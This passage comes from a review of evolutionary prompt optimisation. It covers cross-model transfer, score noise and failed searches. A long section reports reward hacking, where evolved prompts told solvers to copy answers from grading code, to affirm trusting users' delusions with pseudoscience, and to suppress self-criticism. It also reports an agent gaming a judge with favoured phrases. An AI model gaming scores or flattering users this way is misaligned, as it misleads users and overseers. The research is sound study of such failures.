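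| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | No |

Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved by more than about two points. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Lesort and colleagues made 47 comparisons and did not correct for multiple testing.

To test transfer between models, they took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on each of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied no prompt because its best prompt was still the seed prompt. Of the 49 combinations, 31 scored higher than the seed prompt, 16 scored lower and two scored the same.

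Much of that success comes from one prompt, the one from Jev 1.13, which helped all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Of the 42 combinations that didn't use it, 24 (57%) improved. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, Jev's prompt scored 17.6%, higher than the average score of any optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse.

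A large gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will help another. Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its score on the same test puzzles, so luck probably inflated the gains on the original models. This bias could make the prompts seem to transfer less well than they do, but it can't explain why Flash Lite's prompt hurt performance on other models.

Jev's prompt may have transferred well because Jev picks from the legal moves instead of writing text. It can't lose points for a badly formatted answer, so a prompt could raise its score only by improving its choice of moves, and such advice might help any model. This is a guess from one case.

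### From puzzles to games

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether the improved prompts helped in actual play. Three of the models that had improved played up to ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from each of ten starting positions. They measured regret, which is how much lower Stockfish rated the model's move than its own preferred move, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Model | Mean regret, seed → optimised | Median regret, seed → optimised | Games lost by checkmate, out of 30 |
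|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 |

None of the reductions in mean regret was statistically significant. The test was too noisy to rule out a benefit, because a single missed or allowed checkmate counts for thousands of points and outweighs the ordinary moves. The medians and checkmates mostly improved, but they also come from only 30 short games per model and prompt.

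Prompts evolved on chess puzzles will probably transfer only partly to full games. A puzzle always contains a winning tactic, so advice to look for checks and captures is nearly always relevant. Most positions in a game have no such tactic, and the player must still choose a sound move.

### What do the transferring prompts contain?

The natural explanation is that general procedures transfer and facts about particular training items don't. The prompts mostly fit this. The best SPRIG prompts for all three solvers are two or three sentences about breaking a problem into steps or making a plan, and none mentions a benchmark. MetaSPO's prompt for rating reviews explains how to weigh mixed opinions, defines each point on the five-point scale and specifies the output format, all of which applies to reviews of any product.

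But prompts often contain both. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt evolved to help Qwen3-8B check claims against evidence. It tells the model to split each claim into parts and test them one by one. It also mentions the film *Scary Movie 5*, Sarah Ferguson's wedding dress and Hawaiian politics in 1920, which presumably come from the training claims. These details are probably useless for other claims and mostly harmless, but nobody seems to have tested the prompt without them.

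*APO-DD* comes closest to testing parts of a prompt separately. It optimised the task instruction and the layout of the chat in the prompt, separately and together. The instructions optimised for Qwen3.5-9B matched or beat the seed on Gemma-4-12B. The optimised layouts consistently helped Qwen but were usually worse than the seed on Gemma. This suggests that, at least on this task, a task description transfers better between models than a layout tuned to one model.

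If the scoring program requires a particular answer format, a rule stating that format should help any model that would otherwise break it, but a model that already follows it gains nothing. In *EEVEE*, DeepSeek-V3.2 started at only 42.8% on HumanEval, which is very low for such a capable model, and prompts from a much smaller model raised its score by 34 points. The prompts more likely corrected the format of programs that were already right than taught the model to program, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

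Worked examples seem riskier. In the chess study, SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite were about 78% examples by length, and one consisted of the seed instruction and three solved positions. Another optimiser, which adds only examples, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. The examples in these prompts went straight from the position to the move, so they showed what an answer looks like without explaining how to find it. That might discourage a model like Luna from reasoning at length, but Lesort and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the drop.

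A prompt can also be too short to transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples to the minimum that one model needed, then tested them on five others. The example shortened for Gemma-2-9B averaged 96.7% across the five. The one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five, because the cuts had removed content that Qwen could fill in but the others couldn't. Shortening also reduced performance on the original model in Choi and colleagues' work, though less severely. When they had GPT-4o mini summarise their system prompts, the average gain over the default fell from 11.9 points to 7.4.

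The evidence that some prompts transfer is much stronger than the evidence about which sentences are responsible. None of these studies directly tested which parts matter by taking a whole evolved prompt that transfers, removing its procedures, format rules, examples and item facts one at a time, and running each version on both the original model and a new one.

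## When does the search fail to find a better prompt?

A search can fail even when better prompts exist. The differences between prompts may be too small to detect with the rollouts available, or the budget may run out before the proposer has learned much. A faulty seed can lead the proposer to the wrong diagnosis, and a solver that rarely makes mistakes gives the proposer little to correct. These failures are common. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each, and found the results statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

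### Signal and noise

Prompts get different scores for two reasons. The solver samples its answers, so every score includes some luck, and some prompts really are better than others. Gao and colleagues separate the two. Suppose a search tries $N$ system prompts on one question, with $M$ answers per prompt, and prompt $n$ has a true accuracy of $p_n$. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the true accuracies, the expected variance of the measured scores is the sum of two terms:

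$$\text{noise} = \frac{N-1}{M N^2} \sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n), \qquad \text{signal} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} (p_n - \bar{p})^2.$$

Take two prompts with true accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6, and eight answers each:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{8}\right) \approx 0.0153, \qquad \text{signal} = \frac{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}{2} = 0.0025.$$

The noise is six times the signal, and the worse prompt will match or beat the better one about 44% of the time. Extra answers reduce only the noise, and it takes about 49 per prompt to bring it down to the level of the signal. Even then, the worse prompt will match or beat the better one nearly one time in five. If the true accuracies were 0.5 and 0.55, it would take about 200 answers per prompt to reach that level.

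Gao and colleagues estimated the signal and the noise for Qwen3-4B, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers to each question under each prompt. The signal was much larger than the noise on training questions for IFBench, but smaller than the noise on AIME 2024.

Their search results were consistent with this. GEPA raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 46.9%, compared with 47.0% before the search. Using RL to train a model to write system prompts gave similar results, with 39.5% on IFBench and 47.2% on AIME. This difference between the benchmarks may not hold for other models. With Qwen3-8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured a larger gain on AIME than on IFBench, although both gains came from only a few answers.

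### Why more questions can weaken the signal

Suppose one prompt solves question 1 with probability 0.8 and question 2 with probability 0.4, and another prompt does the reverse. On either question alone, they differ by 40 points and the signal (the variance between the prompts' success rates) is 0.04. Over both questions, each prompt averages 0.6 and the signal is zero. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because the true averages are equal. GEPA's Pareto rule would keep both prompts as parents, but a search that compares only averages couldn't choose between them.

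The formula can be extended to any number of questions. Let $v$ be the average signal on a single question, and let $c$ be the average covariance between two questions, which is positive if the prompts that help on one tend to help on the other. The average signal over $K$ questions is then

$$\frac{v}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)c,$$

while the noise falls in proportion to $1/(KM)$. In the example, $v = 0.04$ and $c = -0.04$, so the signal for $K = 2$ is zero.

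If the search samples the same number of answers for every question, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $v + (K-1)c$. Adding questions makes good prompts easier to identify if $c$ is positive and harder if $c$ is negative. If the total number of answers is fixed, adding questions doesn't change the noise, but it weakens the signal unless every question favours the same prompts to the same degree.

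When Gao and colleagues added questions while keeping the number of answers per question fixed, the ratio fell on AIME and stayed level on IFBench. The level ratio suggests that how well a prompt works on one IFBench question is mostly unrelated to how well it works on the others. The falling ratio suggests that prompts that do better on some AIME questions tend to do worse on others. Gao and colleagues instead interpret the level ratio as a sign that a prompt that works on one IFBench question tends to work on the others, but the formula implies that the ratio should rise in that case. IFBench may be easier to optimise because the prompt matters more on each question.

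### Training on two questions

Gao and colleagues' method, p1, drops most of the training questions before the search starts. It tests a set of system prompts many times on every question, estimates the signal for every possible pair of questions after subtracting the estimated noise, and keeps the pair with the largest signal. Without the subtraction, it would favour questions that the solver gets right about half the time, because sampled answers vary most on those questions. It then uses RL to train Qwen3-4B to write system prompts that do well on the chosen pair.

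They trained on AIME 2024 and tested on two later AIME contests and two from HMMT, another American competition. These are the percentages that Qwen3-4B solved:

| Training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30, GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| All 30, RL | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| One pair, p1 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
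| Another pair, p1 | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| A single question, p1 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

Gao and colleagues reported the better of two high-ranking pairs, which produced a prompt that gained about seven points on AIME 2025 and eight on AIME 2026. The prompt also raised scores on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Choosing the better pair may have inflated the gain a little through the winner's curse, but luck on one test can't explain gains on all four.

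The prompt tells the solver to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends, doubts and backtracking. It doesn't teach competition mathematics, and a solver couldn't learn much of that from two questions. GEPA's prompt from the same contest, by contrast, includes a rule about line segments of length one between the axes, which is useful for very few other problems. The two questions probably worked because performance on them was sensitive to a general habit that helps on many hard problems.

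With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the better pair gained only 1.4 points on AIME 2025 and lost half a point on the February HMMT contest. On IFBench, shrinking the training set from 64 questions to one raised the gain on the training questions from 15 points to 38 but lowered test accuracy from 39.5% to 35.4%. Small sets seem to help only when the search can learn almost nothing from a larger one.

Filtering also didn't make evolutionary search succeed. GEPA scored 46.7% on AIME 2025 with the better pair as its feedback set and 46.4% with that pair as its selection set. The filter also takes a lot of compute. With 16 prompts and 128 answers per prompt on each question, as in the variance measurements, it needs 61,440 answers before the search begins.

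### Where the rollouts go

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates rather than to learn from them, so a search with a small rollout budget may end before it replaces the seed prompt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, tested GEPA on seven benchmarks with five solvers, running each combination three times with a cap of 250 rollouts per run. In 86% of the 105 runs, GEPA returned the seed prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." On five of the benchmarks, just scoring the seed on the selection set would have taken 300 rollouts.

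Their own method, BudgetAPO, keeps one prompt at a time and uses the same small set of tasks for feedback and selection. It chooses the size of that set for each benchmark. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $s$ tasks has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$. Setting this equal to a target $\tau$ gives

$$s = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

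BudgetAPO runs the seed on 16 tasks to estimate $\sigma$, sets $\tau$ to 0.10, and keeps $s$ between 10 and 30. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, $\sigma$ is about 0.48, so the rule gives 23 tasks. On a benchmark that combines many instructions in one request, $\sigma$ is about 0.23 and the rule would give five tasks, so BudgetAPO uses the minimum of ten.

Each round tests two new prompts, so a budget of $B$ rollouts pays for

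$$\left\lfloor \frac{B - 16 - s}{2s} \right\rfloor$$

rounds. With 250 rollouts, that is 11 rounds with ten tasks but only four with 25.

The seed prompt averaged 59.0% across all solvers and benchmarks, GEPA 59.9% and BudgetAPO 63.5%. OPRO, which shows the proposer earlier prompts with their scores, was the best of the other methods at 61.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA needed 500 rollouts to match what BudgetAPO achieved with 100. But on Gemma-4-31B, BudgetAPO stopped improving after 250 rollouts, and GEPA caught up by 1,000.

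The sizing rule seems to help mainly by shrinking evaluations, not by making them more accurate. When Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed set of 20 tasks, Gemma's average fell by 1.8 points. Most of this came from HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 74.3% to 66.1%. The rule had chosen only ten tasks there, which allowed 11 rounds instead of five. On SuperGPQA, where the rule usually chooses more than 20 tasks, the fixed set did slightly better. A standard error of ten points is also too large for BudgetAPO to detect small improvements, so it is best suited to tasks where a rewrite can raise accuracy a lot.

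Another approach is to keep GEPA's full test but use it less often. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tested variants of GEPA that score 20 candidates instead of 30 on the whole selection set and work on several parents at once. In seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark, at least one variant came first. Because several variants had a chance to win each time, this doesn't show that any particular one is better than GEPA.

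The choice of feedback tasks also matters. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced at most one of the three tasks in each feedback batch with one aimed at a known weakness of the parent. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the solver, this raised the average selection score on six benchmarks without using more rollouts. They had first tried choosing all three tasks this way, which produced more children that beat their parents but didn't consistently lead to a better final prompt. A rewrite that fixes the errors in one batch can leave other errors in place or break something that worked.

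### Starting from a faulty seed

The search can make a poor seed prompt worse if the proposer misdiagnoses the seed's failures. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran GEPA on GSM8K from a defective seed, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same seed, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain GEPA's low score.

One proposed explanation for a failed search is that GEPA's proposer goes straight from a few failed attempts to a new prompt. It doesn't have to state which cause it has assumed, and the program doesn't test that assumption separately from the rewrite. Suppose the seed prompt tells the solver to answer in Roman numerals, but the scoring program expects ordinary digits. After reading three wrong answers to problems about fractions, the proposer might add advice about fractions and leave the Roman numeral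 instruction in place. Later rewrites could build on the same misdiagnosis, and it would be hard to tell from the run's record where the search went wrong.

VISTA separates diagnosis from rewriting. It proposes several possible causes of the failures and labels each one. It then writes prompts to address them and tests these in parallel on small batches, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't hold up the others. The labels make it possible to trace what the search tried. To avoid getting stuck, VISTA sometimes restarts at random or tries an option that doesn't currently look best. Restarts should be especially useful when the seed prompt is faulty, because all of its descendants may inherit the fault.

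A short seed prompt is usually less of a problem than a faulty one, because rewriting can add what is missing, as it did for GEPA on HotpotQA. Starting from several different prompts may also help. On film reviews, EvoPrompt lost little accuracy even when it started from the ten worst available prompts.

The GSM8K result shows that a search can lower test accuracy, but one faulty seed isn't enough to tell how often this happens. GEPA returns the prompt with the best selection score, so the drop also suggests that the selection scores in that run predicted test accuracy poorly.

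### When there is nothing left to correct

If every prompt gets a perfect score, the search has no basis for choosing between them. Nottingham gives a small example in *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'*. Choi and colleagues had tested MetaSPO mainly on a model with three billion parameters. Nottingham ran it with Claude Opus 4.5 as the solver on mathematical questions from Stack Exchange, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

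Opus scored about 100% with every prompt. In each round, MetaSPO tested three task instructions and then nine system prompts on ten problems. They all tied, so it picked one arbitrarily. The proposer was still instructed to analyse what was wrong with the current prompt, and with no errors to read, it made up faults such as vagueness. "You are a helpful assistant" gradually grew into a much longer description of an adaptive, knowledgeable assistant, but the score stayed the same.

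This was one informal trial, and the judge was weaker than the solver, so it may have accepted some wrong answers. But whether or not the answers were right, the search can't improve the score if the scoring program finds no errors.

A stricter acceptance rule prevents the drift but doesn't produce progress. GEPA would reject every rewrite here, because no child can beat a parent with a perfect score. In one of Yoo and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 5 already got a perfect training score with the seed prompt.

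The search can run short of failures to learn from before the solver reaches 100%. If the solver succeeds on 98% of tasks, about 94% of random three-task batches contain no failures, so most of the rollouts meant for feedback give the proposer no useful information. At a 60% success rate, only about 22% of batches contain no failures. *ESPO* (2026) describes a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GEPA started from a strong prompt, it kept adding minor rules, so the prompt grew longer while accuracy stagnated.

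### When the same search gives different results

A single failed search doesn't show that a task can't be improved, and a success may not be repeatable, because even an unchanged prompt can score differently from one test to the next. Yoo and colleagues tested an evolved prompt twice on the same 45 AIME problems with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the model got five fewer right the second time. Repeating the search adds more variation because it can end with a different prompt.

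Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both sources for GEPA and six other methods. They ran each search at least eight times and tested every result 8 or 16 times. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of repeated tests of the same prompt, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of true quality between runs (a different $\tau$ from BudgetAPO's target). The result of one search, tested once, then has a standard deviation of

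$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GEPA raised GPT-5.4 nano's average success rate from 48.4% to 60.6%. But $\tau$ was 7.4 points and $\sigma$ was 2.9, so a single result would typically be off by about eight points. On SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, $\tau$ was only 0.4 points and $\sigma$ was 1.3, so a single run would have given a good estimate.

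This makes it hard to tell which method is better. In nine papers on agent evolution, the new method's median lead over its closest competitor was 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of that size would take about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

One paper argues that searches stall mainly because they can't identify improvements, not because proposers fail to write them. In its test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted Terminal-Bench tasks with 100 different skills, which are documents of advice for an agent. Comparing two skills by one attempt each identified the better one only 49.7% of the time. GEPA's selection rule, with two attempts per skill, did no better.

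The evidence that much better skills existed is weaker. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best averaged 8.3 points above the mean over 160 attempts, but the luckiest could have had a similar lead even if all 100 were equally good. Zeng and colleagues found that picking the best skill for each task would gain 3.3 to 3.4 points more than luck would produce if the skills were equally good. For short classification prompts, Hu and Tang had found the opposite problem, in which later generations contained very few clearly better rewrites. Which problem is worse probably depends on the task and on how noisy its scores are.

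Zeng and colleagues also retested every version from eight GEPA runs and eight runs of a skill optimiser on Terminal-Bench. Scores recorded during the searches had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting they changed by between −3.2 and +0.4 points. But the searches were very short. GEPA had at most 128 rollouts and 18 selection tasks, enough for at most four accepted children.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found similar instability in web-browsing agents that write themselves notes after each task. They used GPT-5-mini and ran each experiment three times. On 180 tasks on a GitLab site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with a note-taking method called ReasoningBank. Across two note-taking methods and 12 groups of tasks, the variation between runs increased in 17 of 24 cases, although three runs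 give only a rough estimate of that variation.

The order of the tasks also mattered. With the WebArena benchmark's tasks in their default order, roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lost 4.5 points.

In one example from Ye and colleagues, when a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with a formula for points on a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method in its notes. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method on later tasks. Evolved prompts also inherit text from earlier versions, so a lucky but unhelpful rule could spread through a prompt search in the same way, though Ye and colleagues didn't test prompt searches.

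## What evolves when the score rewards the wrong behaviour?

If the scoring program rewards something the developer doesn't want, the search tends to evolve prompts that produce it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the behaviour raises the measured score (the proxy reward) while lowering the quality the developer cares about (the true reward). A gain from reward hacking can persist in full on held-out tasks because the same flawed program scores them too, whereas a gain from luck with the selection tasks disappears.

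### Small samples and flawed scores

Suppose a search replaces the seed prompt with a new one. Let $\Delta_{\text{sel}}$ be the gain in score on the selection set, $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ the gain that the same scoring program would measure over all possible tasks, and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ the gain in true quality on the same scale. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} - \Delta_{\text{true}} = (\Delta_{\text{sel}} - \Delta_{\text{all}}) + (\Delta_{\text{all}} - \Delta_{\text{true}}).$$

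Adding tasks shrinks the first bracket, which is the overstatement caused by a small selection set, but doesn't affect the second, which comes from the scoring program.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples of flawed scores from prompt searches run for commercial document and code review. In one search, a language model judged whether an agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers. The proposer began writing prompts that made the agent open every explanation with stock phrases full of words the judge rewarded. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Testing on new documents probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the judge would have rewarded the same words there. The test suites were small and each figure comes from a single run, so these examples show that reward hacking happens but not how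 often.

Some scoring errors are harmless. In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A judge that gives every answer an extra half point won't mislead a search, but one that gives it only for a particular word will, because any prompt can ask for that word.

The flaw may also be in code that people don't think of as part of the score. Another of Wahi's searches tuned the instructions of a model that rates code from 1 to 5, so that its ratings would match a set of reference scores. In an early version, the proposer replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote responses that the program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original ratings, which were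 mostly 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the broken prompt.

Searches that evolve programs can exploit a flawed score in even more ways. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code. In one user's experiment, the system created a new list type and redefined its length.

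Wrong labels can do similar damage. A bug in Wahi's data labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses but was scored as wrong, so the search deleted the tax rules from the prompt. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that deliberately corrupted feedback can also steer a search towards harmful prompts.

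### Three environments with known flaws

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with known ways to exploit the score. They used GEPA to evolve system prompts for a solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and separately trained the same solver with RL. GEPA's proposers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be a user's opinion, a black square beside one option or a piece of code that appears to check the answer. The proxy reward is 1 for following the hint when there is one, and for answering correctly when there isn't.
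- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users who ask about a delusional or far-fetched belief. Summaries of past conversations show whether each user trusts AI uncritically or checks its advice. The proxy reward favours agreeing with the trusting users and giving the sceptical ones a sensible answer.
- **Word Chain** asks for a short chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase. The user also asks the solver to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge reads these criticisms before scoring the chain, so an honest solver risks a lower score.

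These are the results for some of the highest-scoring evolved prompts. The hacking rate is the share of responses that used the exploit when it was available.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, answer-checking code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

In Hinted MMLU, a solver that always follows the hints can't get a true reward above 0.5, because every hint is wrong. In Word Chain, true reward is the average of a score for the chain, judged without commentary, and a score for including real self-criticism.

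The prompts state these strategies explicitly. The Hinted MMLU prompt tells the solver to choose the letter in the checking code even if it is factually wrong. The sycophancy prompt sorts users into believers and sceptics, tells the solver never to cast doubt on a believer's idea, and suggests quantum physics and parapsychology as supporting evidence. The Word Chain prompt tells the solver to call every link valid and never express doubt.

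### How often is the strategy written down?

A developer could look for reward hacking in an RL-trained model by reading the reasoning it writes before each answer. With an evolved prompt, the developer can read the prompt instead. To compare these two checks, Biddulph and Carroll grouped models by hacking rate. Among responses that contained reward hacking, they measured how often a GPT-5 judge found the hacking strategy stated in the evolved prompt or in the RL-trained model's reasoning.

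The difference was largest in Word Chain. Among models with similarly high hacking rates, the share that stated the strategy was 93% for prompts from searches in which the proposer was told to look for exploits, 32% for prompts from an ordinary GEPA search, and 1% for the reasoning of RL-trained models. In Targeted Sycophancy, RL-trained models that hacked more than 80% of the time stated the strategy in 45% of cases, and evolved prompts stated it clearly more often. In Hinted MMLU, 95% of all evolved prompts stated the strategy. The gap was smaller there because Qwen tends to mention the hint in its reasoning even before training.

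One reason for the gap is that a strategy stated once in a prompt covers every response, whereas a model has to state it in its reasoning each time. The proposer was also explicitly asked for reward-hacking strategies in most of the searches, which makes it less surprising that the prompts contain them. The 32% figure for ordinary GEPA is a better guide to what a developer would see, but it comes from one search. Only one of the nine ordinary searches in Word Chain, and one of nine in Targeted Sycophancy, produced hacking rates above 60%. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that safety training made the proposers reluctant to suggest exploits.

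The choice of judge affects the size of the gap but probably not its direction. GPT-5 agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 relabelled a sample, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the reasoning texts. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that using Opus would raise the 45% figure for sycophancy to about 75%, still below the figure for the prompts.

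The result also applies only to simple exploits. Biddulph and Carroll chose all three environments because they reward behaviour that a model can carry out without reasoning first. A complicated exploit in a coding task usually requires reasoning, which is then more likely to reveal the exploit. In such cases, they don't expect evolved prompts to be easier to monitor than reasoning.

A prompt can also describe an exploit that the solver doesn't use, so finding out what the solver does requires a test. In Hinted MMLU, 30 of the 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less still contained instructions to hack. Most of these 30 were for a hint in which the solver appears to have already given a wrong answer. The evolved prompt told the solver to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to anchor on its previous response. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's instruction,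 one such prompt's proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Removing the exploit

Because the strategy is written in the prompt, someone can delete it without retraining the model. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation. They gave Gemini 3 Pro an evolved prompt and a description of the exploit, and told it to remove any instructions that could cause the behaviour and keep the rest. On average, this reduced hacking and raised true reward in all three environments, but it also lowered proxy reward.

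In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, one prompt had separate instructions for trusting and sceptical users. Sanitisation removed the instructions for trusting users, along with the test for telling the two groups apart. Everyone then received the reply meant for sceptics, which empathises with the user, says there is no scientific evidence for the belief, offers a psychological explanation and recommends professional support. The search had learned the instructions for sceptics because the score rewarded them for half of the users.

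Sanitisation is harder when the person or model editing the prompt doesn't know what the exploit is. Biddulph and Carroll repeated the process with only a general definition of reward hacking. The results were similar in two environments but much worse in Word Chain:

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| As evolved | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
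| Sanitised with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". This looks like an ordinary formatting rule unless the reader knows that every user asks for a critique. Whoever edits the prompt therefore also needs to see typical user requests.

Even a specific description of an exploit covers only that exploit. One sanitised Word Chain prompt still describes ordinary word pairs such as "The car" as acceptable and high-scoring, although the user asked for set phrases. This seems to be a second exploit, which relies on a lenient judge. The true reward wouldn't fully reveal it either, because the same kind of judge decides whether the links are valid.

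The true reward in Targeted Sycophancy is also only a rough measure of answer quality. It rewards recommending human contact and showing empathy in every reply, and Biddulph and Carroll say that maximising it would be undesirable in practice. The higher true reward after sanitisation is good evidence that the prompts became less sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the answers were good.

### Learning from an RL-trained teacher

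RL earned more proxy reward than any evolved prompt in two of the three environments, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many rollouts. This limits the use of prompt search for finding flaws in a score, because RL may still find an exploit when the evolved prompt contains none.

To narrow the gap, Biddulph and Carroll trained a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with RL to use as a teacher, then ran GEPA with the original model as the solver. For each task in the feedback batch, they gave the proposer the solver's and teacher's responses and scores side by side. They prompted it to write instructions that would help the solver match the teacher.

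In Word Chain, the teacher raised the final proxy reward by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no significant difference in the other two environments, though the test in Targeted Sycophancy had only nine searches per condition and could have missed a moderate effect. Showing the proposer the teacher's reasoning as well as its responses didn't significantly help in any environment. The method may therefore work with models whose reasoning is hidden or unreadable.

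The teacher's main use is to produce a readable description of what RL taught a model. It doesn't save computation, since someone has to train it first. If the solver earns less reward with the evolved prompt than the teacher does, the description in that prompt is missing something the teacher learned.

RL also found more exploits than evolutionary search in a different kind of test. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B for strategies that would score well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. RL found 61% of the loopholes on average. With the same number of attempts, a population search based on EvoPrompt found 53%, about the same share as sampling all the strategies in one pass.

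A language-model judge also rated the evolutionary search's strategies as less feasible, at 1.9 out of 4 compared with 2.8 for RL. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rating to invented details about the institutions. Evolution was worse than RL at exploiting these rules, but it still found more than half of the loopholes without changing any weights.

### What a readable prompt can hide

If the solver already shows a behaviour without being told to, the evolved prompt may not mention it. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the user asked for a "ruthlessly critical" assessment but didn't explicitly require a list of flaws. Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the system prompt said, so the search didn't need to add an instruction against criticism. A developer who read only the evolved prompt would have missed the problem. Measuring how often the solver hacks under the seed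 prompt would help catch such cases.

Some wording encourages hacking without describing it. Biddulph and Carroll found this most often in sanitised prompts, where harmless-looking remnants of the original strategy still had an effect. One remnant described the solver as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the answer from the checking code more often. Another told the solver to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Sanitising the prompts reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

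Two reasonable instructions can also conflict. Some prompts from the earlier version of Word Chain banned weak links and required every chain to be three words long. When the solver couldn't follow both rules, it typically used a weak link and didn't disclose it.

Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful reader would notice most of these remnants, and that shorter prompts should make this easier. They had Gemini 3 Pro split prompts into pieces and repeatedly test versions with different pieces removed. Prompts could shrink to less than half their original length while keeping at least 95% of their reward, and the shortened prompts stated the exploit as often as the originals. One Hinted MMLU prompt went from 742 characters to 208, while its proxy reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

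All these results come from one solver, and Biddulph and Carroll knew which exploits to look for. They didn't test whether people reading the prompts could find an exploit that nobody had planted.

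## How can overfitting be prevented or detected?

The most dependable protection is to keep some tasks out of the search and judge the final prompt on those. This takes little compute, but it only detects overfitting, which is harder to prevent. Larger selection sets give more accurate scores but don't always lead to better prompts, and in the most careful test so far, stricter rules for accepting new prompts didn't improve the results of whole searches.

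### Separate tasks for separate decisions

A search can overfit its selection tasks even if the proposer never reads them. If it does, the selection score is a poor guide to when to stop the search and which prompt to return.

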